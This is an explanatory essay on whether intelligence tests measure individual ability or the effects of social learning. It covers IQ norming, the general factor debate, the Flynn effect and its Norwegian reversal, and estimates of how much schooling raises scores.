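# Do intelligence tests measure individual ability or the effects of social learning?

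## What an intelligence test scores, and what it leaves out

An intelligence test is a standard set of questions and puzzles that people answer on their own, used to estimate how well each person reasons, remembers and uses knowledge. The French psychologist Alfred Binet and the psychiatrist Théodore Simon built the first practical one in 1905 to identify schoolchildren who needed extra help. Psychologists now use such tests to diagnose intellectual disability, place pupils in special programmes and select employees. The result is usually an IQ (intelligence quotient), which compares the taker with people of the same age. The average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

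An IQ score is given to one person, but that person learned the words in the vocabulary questions from parents, teachers and books, and may have learned ways of solving puzzles from them too. People have long argued over whether the score measures the individual or the teaching. That question is too broad to have a good answer, because other people can affect a score in several ways and the testing procedure deals with each of them differently.

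### From answers to an IQ

The most widely used test for adults is the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, now in its fifth edition (WAIS-5). It covers ages 16 to 90, and the seven subtests behind the IQ take about 45 minutes, according to *Measure more with WAIS-5*, a brochure from the publisher, Pearson. An examiner gives them to the taker in person, on paper or on a pair of tablets. In Vocabulary, the taker explains what words mean, and in Similarities, how two things are alike. In Block Design, the taker copies a pattern with coloured blocks. In Matrix Reasoning, which is a matrix test, the taker picks the missing piece of a pattern. In Figure Weights, the taker works out how to balance a pictured pair of scales. In Digit Sequencing, the taker repeats a string of digits in numerical order, and in Coding, copies the symbols that go with a row of numbers as fast as possible. Correct answers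 earn points, which add up to a raw score for each subtest.

A raw score of 15 on Matrix Reasoning can be interpreted only by comparing it with other people's scores. Norming makes that comparison by using a sample of the population to convert raw scores into IQ. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) describes the sample for the current edition as 2,020 people who took the test between February 2023 and January 2024, with 180 in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each band from 70 to 90. The publisher matched them to the US census on sex, ethnicity, education and region.

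Pearson's *WAIS-5 Score Report with Demographically Referenced Scores* (2024) shows the conversion for a fictional 70-year-old woman. Her 15 points on Matrix Reasoning become a scaled score of 11, where the average for her age is 10. Her seven scaled scores sum to 64, which converts to an IQ of 94, with a margin of error from 89 to 99. The report also shows how her results change when the same answers are compared with those of other groups. Compared with people aged 20 to 34, her Matrix Reasoning score drops from 11 to 8, while her Vocabulary score rises from 14 to 15. Compared with people of similar education (she has 16 years of it), her overall result falls from the 34th percentile to the 21st.

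IQ scores are still highly consistent. Winter and colleagues give the IQ a reliability of 0.97, where 1 would mean no measurement error, and a correlation of 0.93 between two sittings about a month apart. This consistency doesn't establish what the test measures.

### Fluid and crystallised ability

The gap between the woman's two subtest scores is typical for her age. In the 1940s the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed that intelligence has two components. Fluid ability is skill at reasoning through unfamiliar problems, and psychologists usually test it with abstract puzzles such as matrices. Crystallised ability is skill at using learned knowledge, such as vocabulary and general information.

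Fluid and crystallised ability age very differently. In *Cognitive Aging Revisited*, Winter, Dale and colleagues (2025) scored all the adults in the WAIS-5 norming sample by the norms for ages 25 to 34. People aged 85 to 90 averaged 76.5 on fluid reasoning and 91.7 on verbal comprehension, the crystallised part of the test, with a mean IQ of 77.8. Scored against their own age group, the same people average about 100, because the norms set each age group's average at 100. The comparison is between people born in the 1930s and people born in the 1990s, so not every difference between them comes from ageing. Adjusting for education moved the averages by less than three points, but other differences between generations still affect the figures.

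Cattell also proposed investment theory to explain how the two components are connected. In this theory, children use fluid ability to learn, and the knowledge they build up over years is their crystallised ability. Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024), in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition*, add that this process also depends on time, interest, memory and, most important for this question, opportunities to learn. *Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence* cites work suggesting that children from better-off homes have more chances to turn fluid ability into knowledge. So on Cattell's account a vocabulary score reflects both a person's reasoning ability and what other people offered to teach them, and nobody can tell from the score how much each contributed.

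The evidence that fluid ability comes first and knowledge grows out of it, as investment theory holds, is weaker than the theory's fame suggests. If the theory is right, a matrix test should measure a person's ability apart from what they have been taught. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017) gave a vocabulary test and a matrix test to 785 people aged 14 to 24, and tested 566 of them again about a year and a half later. As investment theory predicts, people with high matrix scores gained more vocabulary (a standardised effect of 0.14). But people with large vocabularies also gained more on the matrices, and this effect was if anything stronger (0.20). A model with influence running in both directions fitted the data far better than either investment theory or a model in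 which one general ability drives both scores.

Scherrer and colleagues followed 341 German pupils for a year and found no significant effect of fluid ability on gains in knowledge. Most of the earlier studies they reviewed had found an effect, but those studies differed so much in age groups, tests and methods that they judged the overall evidence inconclusive.

These are observational studies with small effects, and an unmeasured factor could cause both kinds of gain. But Kievit and colleagues offer a believable mechanism, which is that people with more words can break a puzzle into parts they can name and hold those parts in mind more easily. If that is right, some of what people learn from others also contributes to their fluid scores, so a matrix test does not fully exclude the effects of teaching.

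### The general factor

Researchers agree that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. The general factor, or g, is a statistical summary of this pattern. Researchers extract it by factor analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for as much as possible of the way the scores vary together. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that g usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in test scores.

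People disagree about what g means. On the common interpretation, it is a real capacity that causes people to do well on tests of all kinds. If so, an IQ score is a fairly direct measure of something inside the individual. This interpretation seems natural because, if many separate abilities lay behind the tests, we would expect some pairs of tests to be unrelated.

Positive correlations among all intelligence tests are compatible with one underlying ability or with many. In *The Fundamental Intuition*, published by Cato Unbound, the University of Virginia psychologist Eric Turkheimer imagines just two unrelated abilities, h and i. Every test draws on some mixture of them, and more of either ability never lowers a score. Suppose one test measures a₁h + b₁i and another measures a₂h + b₂i. If h and i are independent and each has a variance of 1, the covariance of the two tests is a₁a₂ + b₁b₂,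 which is positive whenever the weights are. Even a test that is nine parts h to one part i will correlate at about 0.22 with a test that has the proportions reversed. Turkheimer likens g, the general factor of intelligence, to a line of longitude, which is useful for navigation but is not a physical feature of the earth.

In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi used a simulation to adapt an argument that Godfrey Thomson first made in 1914. Shalizi gave 1,000 imaginary people 2,766 independent abilities each and built 11 imaginary tests, each of which added up several hundred of those abilities. Some abilities counted towards more than one test. A factor analysis of the results produced a single general factor that described 48 per cent of the variation, and the data passed a standard check for whether one factor was enough. A general factor kept appearing over a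 thousand new runs, describing 29 per cent of the variation on average, even though the simulation contained no general ability.

Shalizi concedes that the simulation is too tidy, since its imaginary test batteries pass a one-factor check that real ones fail. It does show that finding a general factor is very poor evidence for a general capacity, though it doesn't prove that no such capacity exists. The algebra also works if the underlying abilities are learned rather than inborn. Habits that schools teach, such as sorting things into abstract categories or working quickly and in silence, could affect scores on many subtests at once and help produce the correlations.

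IQ scores predict performance at school and, less strongly, at work. Scores at about age 11 correlate with national examination results at 16 at up to 0.8, according to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*. *The Role of Need for Cognition and Its Interaction with Fluid Intelligence* cites a meta-analysis that put the correlation between intelligence and school grades at 0.54. Estimates of the correlation with job performance have been shrinking. For years the standard figure was 0.51. A 2022 reanalysis lowered it to 0.31, and *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which pooled 153 samples and 40,740 people from studies done in this century, found 0.22. The debate continues, and in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*, Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping such tests in hiring and admissions.

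Even 0.22 can be useful to an employer who must choose among strangers. But Turkheimer and Shalizi both accept that the scores predict outcomes, and this is compatible with their argument. A credit score predicts who will default, but nobody concludes that creditworthiness is a biological trait. The strongest predictions are also the ones a critic would expect. If an IQ score at 11 already reflects a good deal of successful learning from other people, it should predict results in an examination at 16, which largely tests more of that learning. The predictive record is a good reason to take the scores seriously, but it doesn't show how much of what they measure came from other people.

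### Where other people enter the score

Other people are relevant to an intelligence test in four ways. They taught the test taker beforehand, they taught everyone else of the same age, they could help during the test, and they may learn something from the test taker.

What the test taker learned beforehand directly affects the raw score. The examiner marks only whether a definition is right, so a child earns the same points for a word heard at dinner as for one worked out from context. This is most obvious for Vocabulary, but it also applies to the matrix puzzles if the link from vocabulary to matrix gains is causal.

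Norming removes the effect of teaching that a whole cohort receives. Suppose a person's raw score has two parts: a, which varies from person to person, and c, which everyone in the cohort shares because they went through the same schools and grew up with the same sorts of books, games and diagrams.

raw score = a + c

IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − cohort mean) / SD

The cohort mean is the average of a, plus c. Subtracting it from a person's raw score cancels c and leaves the difference between that person's a and the average a. The standard deviation (SD) doesn't depend on c either, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the spread. Each person's IQ would therefore be the same whether c were zero or enormous. If a shared education also multiplied everyone's raw score by the same factor, that factor would cancel too, because it would multiply both the top and bottom of the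 fraction. Publishers use lookup tables instead of this formula, but the tables have the same effect.

Suppose a woman gets a raw score of 38 when her cohort's mean is 30 and the standard deviation is 8. She is one standard deviation above average, so her IQ is 115. Against a later cohort with a mean of 42 and the same standard deviation, the same raw score would put her half a standard deviation below average, and her IQ would be 92.5. If she had grown up with the later cohort and gained the same 12 points as everyone else, her raw score would be 50 and her IQ would again be 115. She would be able to solve more problems, but her IQ would not show the gain because the cohort's mean had risen by the same amount.

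They can appear by accident when the norms are out of date. An examiner who looked up her 50 points in the earlier cohort's table would report an IQ of 137.5. Raw scores rose for much of the twentieth century, which is the "Flynn effect" in the title of the paper by Winter and colleagues. This rise is one reason publishers collect new norms every 10 to 15 years.

Only what everyone shares cancels out. If half of a cohort gets a kind of teaching worth 10 points and the other half does not, the mean rises by 5, and the first half gains 10 points on the rest. That difference stays in a. The part of the score that varies between people therefore includes the effects of talkative parents, private tuition and a good school, to the extent that other people of the same age went without them. This makes it different from what a person would have managed without teachers.

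Examiners may not help during the test, but they can give corrective feedback on sample items and a few specified early ones. On Western Kentucky University's *WISC-V Observation Form*, a checklist for people learning to give the children's version of the Wechsler test, the supervisor confirms that the trainee read the directions word for word, gave only the proper prompts and stopped at the right place. Group tests have similar rules. Under South Carolina Department of Education guidance for a test given to whole classes, the person in charge must read the script exactly as printed and help anyone struggling with the practice questions before the subtest begins.

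Test-takers must work without help because the people in the norming sample worked alone, and a score earned with help could not be compared with theirs. But this means that two children who fail the same puzzle get the same mark, even if one would have solved it after a single hint and the other would not have solved it after ten. Asking a colleague, looking something up and learning from a correction are a large part of how people handle hard problems in ordinary life, but during the test they are either impossible or count as cheating.

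Intelligence tests also do not measure what the taker gives to other people. No item tests whether someone can explain a method so well that a whole class can use it, or come up with a notation that other people then think in. Because scores are normed, helping others can even lower the taker's own IQ. Suppose the woman with 38 points, in the cohort with a mean of 30 and an SD of 8, teaches everyone else a trick that she already knew and that is worth 4 points. The mean rises to 34, her raw score stays the same, and her IQ falls from 115 to 107.5. No single teacher shifts a national norm by that much, but a smaller rise in the mean would still lower her IQ.

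## Puzzle scores that rose from one generation to the next

Norming hides whatever a whole cohort has learned, but researchers can measure the gain from one generation to the next by giving both the same test and comparing raw scores, the number of correct answers. The largest gains were on matrix puzzles, which psychologists had designed so that teaching would make little difference, and not on vocabulary and general knowledge, where gains from better teaching would be expected.

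### Tests without words

The British psychologist John Raven published his Progressive Matrices in 1938. He was a student of Charles Spearman, who had proposed the general factor and thought it involved seeing how things are related. The puzzles consist of abstract figures, and people can solve them without reading or knowing any facts.

Cattell, who had separated fluid from crystallised ability, followed the same reasoning in his Culture Fair test, which also uses abstract drawings instead of words. The drawings combine shapes everyone has seen, such as lines and circles, in arrangements that are new to almost everyone. People from different schools, classes and countries should therefore be equally prepared for the test, and any difference in their scores should come from how well they reason.

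Psychologists came to treat Raven's test as close to a pure measure of reasoning. *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990) reports that when researchers map mental tests by how strongly their scores correlate, Raven's test is at the centre, surrounded by other tests of complex reasoning. Armies in several Western countries gave it to recruits, and clinicians used it with patients who had trouble with language.

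The case for puzzle tests is incomplete, because the figures in a puzzle can be new to everyone while the method for solving it is familiar to only some people.

### Solving one item

Carpenter and colleagues worked through the harder version of Raven's test, in which each puzzle is a grid of three rows and three columns, and found that five types of rule cover almost all of the items:

- Constant in a row: a feature stays the same along a row but changes from row to row.
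- Quantitative progression: a size, position or number goes up or down by a step from each cell to the next.
- Addition or subtraction: two of the figures in a row combine, or one is taken from another, to make the third.
- Distribution of three values: three versions of a feature, such as three shapes, each occur once in a row.
- Distribution of two values: a feature occurs in two of the cells in a row and is missing from the other.

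Most of the harder items combine several rules. Here is an invented item that uses three.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | circle, 1 dot, star | square, 2 dots, cross | triangle, 3 dots, star and cross |
| Middle row | square, 2 dots, moon | triangle, 3 dots, moon and arrow | circle, 4 dots, arrow |
| Bottom row | triangle, 3 dots, ring and leaf | circle, 4 dots, ring | ? |

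The large shapes follow a rule called distribution of three values. The top row has a circle, a square and a triangle, and the middle row has the same shapes in a different order. The bottom row has a triangle and a circle so far, so the missing cell needs a square.

The top row has 1, 2 and 3 dots and the middle row has 2, 3 and 4, so the bottom row should have 3, 4 and 5.

The small marks are harder. The top row looks like addition, with a star and a cross combining in the right-hand cell. But addition fails in the middle row, where a moon is followed by a moon and an arrow, and then by an arrow alone. The taker has to drop addition and find a rule that fits both rows. The rule is that each row has two kinds of mark and each kind appears in exactly two cells. The bottom row already has two rings but only one leaf, so the missing cell has a leaf and no ring. The answer is a square with five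 dots and a leaf. A taker who stuck with addition would look for a square with five dots, a ring and a leaf, and a test designer would probably include that as a wrong option. Some of the wrong options in Raven's test likewise fit only some of the rules.

The test taker has to treat shape, number and marks as three separate puzzles, expect a rule to hold in every row, and give up a promising rule when it fails. They also have to accept that a star in one row and a moon in the next can count as the same thing because they play the same part. None of this requires knowledge of stars or moons. The instructions for Raven's test only tell people to look along the rows and down the columns, work out the rules and use them to find the missing piece. Someone who has spent ten years on school exercises, charts and diagrams has had a lot of practice at the other steps.

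Even deciding which parts belong together can be difficult. Carpenter and colleagues describe an item made of rectangles, curves and straight lines. The test taker can find its rules only by grouping the horizontal figures together and the vertical figures together, whatever their shape. Most people would first look for a separate rule for each shape, which doesn't work.

To see how people do this, the researchers tracked the eye movements of 12 students who talked aloud while solving 34 of the puzzles. All the students worked in small steps, comparing pairs of cells and finding one rule at a time. The number of rules in an item accounted for 57 per cent of the variation in error rates, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in keeping track of partial results. In another experiment, 45 students took Raven's test and also solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of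 discs between pegs, using a method the researchers had taught them. The method requires holding a long chain of subgoals in mind, and errors on the puzzle correlated at 0.77 with errors on Raven's test. Carpenter and colleagues concluded that high scorers differ from low scorers mainly in managing many goals at once and in finding abstract relations.

### The size of the rise

Raven's test was well suited to comparing generations, because armies kept giving the same puzzles to each new intake. In *Solving the IQ Puzzle*, James Flynn recalls receiving data on Dutch men from a Dutch colleague in November 1984. Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand after whom the Flynn effect is named, published the data in 1987 with results from 13 other countries. Dutch conscripts had gained about 21 IQ points on a Raven-type test in a single generation, between 1952 and 1982. Conscription makes this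 unusually good evidence, because it brings in most of a country's young men and not only those who volunteer for a study.

A gain of 21 points means the average conscript of 1952 would have an IQ of 79 by the standards of 1982. If the spread of scores had stayed the same, more than a quarter of the 1952 intake would have fallen below 70, roughly the level at which psychologists consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability. Nobody who knew Dutch men in 1952 would believe that so many of them were intellectually disabled. Either people had become far more intelligent in 30 years, or the test was measuring something that can change a lot without intelligence changing as much.

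Scores also rose in other countries, both rich and poor. British children gained about 14 points on Raven's test between 1942 and 2008. *IQ on the Rise* compares children in Embu, a rural area of Kenya, in 1984 and 1998, and there too the largest gains were on Raven's matrices.

The fullest count comes from Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, who pooled 271 samples with almost four million people from 31 countries, covering 1909 to 2013. Scores on whole test batteries rose by 0.28 IQ points a year, or nearly 30 points over the period. Fluid tests rose by 0.41 points a year, spatial tests by 0.30 and crystallised tests by 0.21. The pace varied a great deal over time:

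| Fluid tests | Points per year | Crystallised tests | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924–1935 | 0.93 | 1912–1937 | 0.26 |
| 1935–1938 | 0.58 | 1937–1948 | 0.04 |
| 1938–1952 | 0.20 | 1948–1962 | 0.36 |
| 1952–1985 | 0.43 | 1962–1987 | 0.30 |
| 1985–2013 | 0.22 | 1987–2011 | 0.04 |

These averages cover big differences between places, with individual samples ranging from a loss of 0.76 points a year to a gain of 1.98. Pietschnig and Voracek used a statistical model that assumes one underlying rate, because most of the original studies did not report the data that a more flexible model needs. Nine in ten samples had an average age below 38, so the figures are weak evidence about older people. But more than 85 per cent of the changes on every type of test were gains, and gains on fluid tests exceeded those on crystallised tests by too much to be an artefact of the method.

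Fluid scores rose more than crystallised scores, which is surprising. If crystallised ability is the part of intelligence that a culture supplies, then a century of mass schooling, cheap books and broadcasting should have raised vocabulary and general knowledge most and left fluid ability roughly where it was.

### What could have caused it

Genetic change is too slow to explain the rise. Marrying outside one's own village reduces the harm from inbreeding and has been proposed as a cause, but Pietschnig and Voracek cite an estimate that it would add at most about three points in 50 years. Stronger evidence against a genetic cause comes from a Norwegian study of 69,000 pairs of brothers, which found the rise within families. Younger brothers outscored older ones, although brothers inherit their genes from the same parents.

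Flynn came to believe that people had learned to think more abstractly. A century ago most people worked on farms or in factories, and the only symbols they dealt with were letters and numbers. Their descendants routinely sort things into categories and reason about hypothetical cases. Flynn and Lawrence Weiss illustrated the difference with a child asked how dusk and dawn are alike. The child thinks first of getting up and going to bed, then of a half-lit sky, but rejects both and answers that dusk and dawn separate day from night. On their account, children today are less likely than their grandparents were to stop at the first similarity they notice.

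This explanation is plausible but vague, since almost any gain on almost any test could count as more abstract thinking. In *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on "Culture-Free" Tests*, Fox and Mitchum (2013) argued more specifically that recent generations have learned to match figures that look different and sit in different places but play the same role, like the star and the moon in the invented item. They predicted that gains would therefore be concentrated on items that need such matching.

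They coded each of the 36 items in the harder version of Raven's test by the number of rules and how dissimilar the matching figures were. They then compared two groups of young adults. The earlier group was 2,256 British air force recruits, applicants for telephone engineering jobs and trainee teachers, born around 1940 and tested around 1961. The later group was 1,611 students born around 1990, from five studies in North America, the Netherlands and South Africa. The groups had nearly the same overall success rate, 60 and 63 per cent, because the earlier group was unusually strong for its time.

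Within each generation, items were harder when they had more rules or more dissimilar figures. But only dissimilarity predicted how much better the later generation did on an item. With the number of rules held constant, dissimilarity correlated at 0.60 with the change in an item's success rate. With dissimilarity held constant, the number of rules correlated at −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. So of the two abilities that Carpenter and colleagues had identified, the later generation's advantage was in finding abstract relations, with no sign of a special advantage in managing many goals.

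This comparison has weaknesses. The groups came from different countries, and the earlier one was mostly male while the later one was mostly female. With only 36 items, the true correlation for dissimilarity could be anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.78. Because the groups had nearly equal total scores, the comparison can show which items gained relative to others but not a general improvement across all items. Still, the same pattern appeared when Fox and Mitchum compared the earlier group with each of the five later samples separately. They had also made a prediction that could easily have failed, and most explanations of the Flynn effect don't come with one.

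Better food and health must have caused some of the rise. Malnutrition lowers scores on fluid tests more than on crystallised ones, and average height rose over much of the same period. Childhood infections, which divert energy from a growing brain, became rarer. In the United States, restrictions on lead in petrol and paint may account for four or five points since the 1970s. Gains slowed sharply during the Second World War, when food was short in many countries. In several countries, including Denmark, Norway and Spain, the spread of scores narrowed, as it would if the worst-fed people had gained most. School reforms aimed at poorer children could also have narrowed it.

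However, nutrition explains the timing of the gains poorly. Its effects should appear in small children and stay about the same size afterwards, but Pietschnig and Voracek found larger gains among adults than among children, especially on fluid and spatial tests. The Dutch conscripts tested in 1962 had been in the womb or newly born during the famine of 1944, yet Flynn found no dip in their scores. Nutrition also doesn't obviously explain why items with dissimilar figures should gain more than items with many rules.

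Growing familiarity with tests could explain some of the rise but hardly 21 points, since children who retake the same test usually gain five or six. People may also have become more willing to guess, which can raise scores on multiple-choice tests. Pietschnig and Voracek cite direct evidence that more guessing raised scores on both fluid and crystallised tests. But scores were already rising before tests of this kind were common, and substantial gains remain after researchers adjust for guessing.

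Pietschnig and Voracek favour an account in which safer and healthier conditions lead people to have fewer children, have them later, and put more effort into developing particular abilities. They add education, economic growth and feedback between people's skills and their surroundings to explain why scores rose more on some kinds of test than others. This account fits their data, but it could fit many other patterns too, because each cause can be present in one country and absent in another. The gains almost certainly had several causes. Learned habits of abstraction seem to be the best explanation for the extra gain on matrices, which made the Flynn effect so puzzling, because only this explanation predicts which puzzles became easier.

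A high matrix score may therefore partly reflect social learning. Nobody explicitly taught the Dutch conscripts that a star can correspond to a moon. If Flynn and Fox and Mitchum are right, the conscripts picked up this habit of reasoning from schools, jobs and other people who already had it, and used it on a test that was supposed to be free of culture.

### Comparing people across generations

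Whether later generations are more intelligent depends on whether the test works in the same way for both. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. In the usual model, a person's score on a subtest is

score = τ + λη + ε

Here η is the person's underlying ability, and λ is the number of points each unit of ability adds. The starting level τ is the expected score of a person of average ability in the reference group, and ε is everything else, including luck. Scores from two generations are comparable only if τ and λ are the same in both. The gap between their average scores is then λ times the gap in their average ability.

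Researchers can check this by comparing several subtests. Suppose that one unit of ability raises scores by 8 points on both a vocabulary test and a matrix test. If ability rose by half a unit between two generations, both averages should rise by 4 points. If vocabulary rises by 1 point and matrices by 7, no single change in ability can produce both results. The starting level must have shifted on at least one of the tests, so that people of the same ability get different scores depending on when they were born.

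The Dutch psychologist Jelte Wicherts and colleagues ran this kind of check in 2004, and Fox and Mitchum cite their analysis and two later ones by other researchers. All three found that invariance fails between generations. Fox and Mitchum then looked for the failure inside Raven's test, using the full answers of 72 people with an average age of 73 and 151 with an average age of 19. When an older and a younger person had the same total, the older one had typically worked out more rules than the total suggested. Everyone took the test between 2008 and 2010, so ageing could explain some of this difference, but it cannot explain why the young adults of 1961 had also struggled with dissimilar figures.

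The 21 points gained by Dutch conscripts therefore cannot be read as 21 points of intelligence. A 21-point difference between two conscripts tested on the same day may mean that one reasons much better than the other, but the same difference between two average conscripts tested 30 years apart may exist largely because only the later one grew up among people who used abstract categories. The failure of invariance also means that we cannot conclude the men of 1952 were dull. The later conscripts could solve more puzzles, and some of that gain may reflect a rise in ability, but the scores alone cannot show how much.

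Pietschnig and Voracek's related conclusion, that the gains did not occur on g, needs more caution. They base it on smaller gains in tests that measure g well, but they classed crystallised tests as the best measures of g and fluid tests as the worst. Carpenter and colleagues, who put Raven's test at the centre of the map, would have ordered them differently. The failure of invariance does not depend on how the tests are ranked.

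### When scores stopped rising

By the 1990s the rise had slowed or stopped in some of the countries with the best records of test scores. Scores levelled off in Norway and Sweden and began to fall in Denmark and Finland, and later Norwegian cohorts scored lower as well. Some researchers suggested that this happened because less intelligent people were having more children. Immigration was another possible explanation, since it changes who takes the tests.

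Both explanations concern which families the test-takers come from, so neither can explain a difference between brothers. In 2018, the Norwegian economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg used conscription records for three decades of birth cohorts to compare men with their own brothers. Scores rose until the cohorts born in the mid-1970s and then fell, and the whole pattern appeared within families. If a changing mix of families had caused it, older and younger brothers would have scored the same on average. The cause must be something that changed between the birth of one brother and the next, such as schooling, the media or health.

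The decline of a few points does not prove that people are becoming less intelligent, just as the 21-point gain does not prove that they became much more intelligent. A test that keeps the same items for decades can become harder for reasons unrelated to ability, for instance when words drop out of use or schools stop drilling a kind of sum.

The reversal is a good test of Robert Shour's proposal that average scores track a society's stock of solved problems, meaning the methods, concepts and words that its members have accumulated and can pass on. The proposal has some support. The rise was too fast for genetic change to explain, it affected whole populations, and part of it seems to consist of a shared way of solving problems. People born into a society that has worked out more of these methods have more to learn from.

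But on Shour's proposal, Norwegian scores should have kept rising. The country's stock of solved problems kept growing after the 1970s, as its libraries grew and its engineers and scientists went on publishing. By conscription age, the later cohorts could look up more than any generation before them. The gains by type of test are also a problem for the proposal, because a growing stock of knowledge should raise scores on tests of knowledge, where gains after 1987 were close to zero.

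The proposal could survive in a weaker form, in which scores depend only on the methods that people of a given age have learned, still practise and need for the test items. Scores could then fall while a society's stock of knowledge grows, for example, if schools and jobs moved on to skills that the test does not cover. But an average score would then be a poor guide to how much a society knows, because it would reflect only the small part of that knowledge that young people remember and can use on the test's puzzles.

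## What an extra year of school does to a score

Generations differ in diet, family size, jobs and much else, so we can't tell from the rise in scores between them how much schooling contributed. Within a generation, people who stay at school longer have higher IQs, but this doesn't show that school raised their scores, because children who already do well on tests tend to stay on. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, followed about 1,000 Scots from childhood to old age. Their IQ at 11 correlated at 0.42 with the years of education they eventually completed, although at 11 they had all had about the same amount of school. Family background could also raise both the scores and the schooling.

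The size of the correlation is also a poor guide to how much schooling raises scores. *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts* reports that the link between Norwegian men's test scores and their education has weakened steadily, but this doesn't necessarily mean that a year of school now teaches less. To isolate the effect of schooling, researchers need to compare people whose schooling differed for a reason unrelated to their ability.

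### A longer compulsory school in Norway

Between 1955 and 1972 Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, which kept pupils at school until they were about 16. Municipalities switched in different years, so a boy's schooling depended partly on where he lived. Brinch and Galloway, in *Schooling in adolescence raises IQ scores* (2012), studied 107,223 men born between 1950 and 1958, whom the army had tested at about 19. They compared the change in average scores in municipalities that had just adopted the reform with the change over the same years in those that had not. This removes the effects of lasting differences between places and of the general rise in scores.

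The reform raised average IQ by 0.603 points and average schooling by only 0.163 years, since many boys had already been staying on by choice. If the reform affected scores only by lengthening schooling, then

effect of one year = 0.603 / 0.163 ≈ 3.7 IQ points

An ordinary regression of IQ on years of schooling gives 5.1 points for the same men. Selection probably explains the difference from the 3.7-point estimate, but that estimate's margin of error runs from about 1.9 to 5.5, so the data cannot show how much selection there was.

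Brinch and Galloway also checked whether the reform had come first to places where scores were already rising faster. They pretended that each municipality had switched two years earlier or later than it did, and these imaginary reforms had no significant effect.

A harder problem is that the reform changed what pupils learned as well as how long they stayed in school. Before the reform, academic middle schools were often too far from rural homes, and the alternative was usually a one-year practical course. Afterwards, everyone followed the same academic curriculum. Some of the gain may therefore have come from different lessons for boys who would have stayed on anyway, in which case 3.7 points overstates the effect of an extra year.

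Once every municipality had nine years of school, new norms would have removed the gain from IQ scores, as they do with anything a whole cohort learns.

### Test dates in Sweden

The Swedish army used to test almost all men at around their eighteenth birthday. Its six centres had limited capacity, so it spread out the test dates, using only each man's birthdate, his parish and sometimes his expected year of graduation. Among men who matched on these, the date was close to random, and two men born on the same day could be tested months apart. A man tested in June had had more schooling than one tested in April, whereas most of the time between a June test and a September test was summer holiday. Researchers could therefore separate the effect of school from the effect of getting older.

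Carlsson, Dahl and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills*, found that ten extra school days raised scores on tests of knowledge by about 1 per cent of a standard deviation and did not raise scores on tests of reasoning. An earlier version by Carlsson, Dahl and Rooth (2012) has the results for each test, from 128,617 pupils on the academic track:

| Test | Task | Effect of 10 school days | Over a 180-day school year |
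|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Pick the word with the same meaning | 1.1% of an SD | about 3 IQ points |
| Technical comprehension | Solve illustrated technical problems | 0.8% of an SD | about 2 IQ points |
| Spatial | Match a drawing of unfolded metal to a solid object | none detected | none detected |
| Logic | Draw a conclusion from a set of statements | none detected | none detected |

Days off added almost nothing to the knowledge scores. Pupils with low grades gained about as much from school on these tests as those with high grades. Reasoning scores were still rising slowly with age at 18, by 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of a standard deviation every ten days, whether or not the pupils were in class. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small effect of lessons on reasoning.

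### Estimates from 600,000 people

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled 142 estimates from 42 datasets with 615,812 people. The average effect of a year of education was 3.4 IQ points, but it depended heavily on how researchers had made the comparison:

| People compared | IQ points per year | Average age at the test |
|---|---|---|
| Same early test score, different amounts of education | 1.2 | 63 |
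| Before and after a change in school law | 2.1 | 48 |
| Born on either side of the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 | 10 |

The cut-off studies use the fact that two children born a few days apart can be a school year apart. Researchers estimate how scores rise with age within each year group and attribute the remaining jump between year groups to schooling. This works only if the age trend would have continued unchanged past the cut-off, which is difficult to check. The estimate is also so high partly because nearly half of the tests covered school subjects such as reading and arithmetic, where a year added 6.2 points, compared with 3.8 on the other tests.

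The studies that match people on an early score have a different weakness, because that score is partly luck. Suppose two children both score 110 at age 11, but one belongs to a group of future graduates who average 115 and the other to a group of early leavers who average 95. If the test has a reliability of 0.9 within each group, the best estimate of a child's true level is a tenth of the way from the score to the group average, which is 110.5 for the future graduate and 108.5 for the early leaver. If the graduate then gets five more years of education, this hidden two-point lead will look like a gain of 0.4 points a year, even if those years taught nothing that the test measures. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) raises this kind of objection to the estimate for higher education, and finds a smaller effect after allowing for unreliable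 tests.

Even so, it is hard to argue that schooling has no effect. All three kinds of study find one, and when Ritchie and Tucker-Drob adjusted for the chance that weak results go unpublished, the estimates fell only to 1.1, 1.4 and 4.2 points. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* (2020) used genetic variants associated with schooling and with intelligence as natural experiments. It found that each affects the other, and estimated the effect of a year of school at 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points. This method relies on the doubtful assumption that the variants linked to schooling affect intelligence only through schooling, but its estimate falls within the range of the other three.

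The gains seem to last for decades. In the studies of school laws, the estimated effect was 1.7 points at age 18 and 2.4 at 71, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the studies that match people on early scores, the estimate fell from 2.2 points at 18 to 0.5 at 83. Nobody has followed the large gains from the cut-off studies into adulthood. Stites, Amin and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Causal Effects of Schooling on Memory at Older Ages* that an extra grade of school in China improves memory in old age by no more than 0.12 standard deviations.

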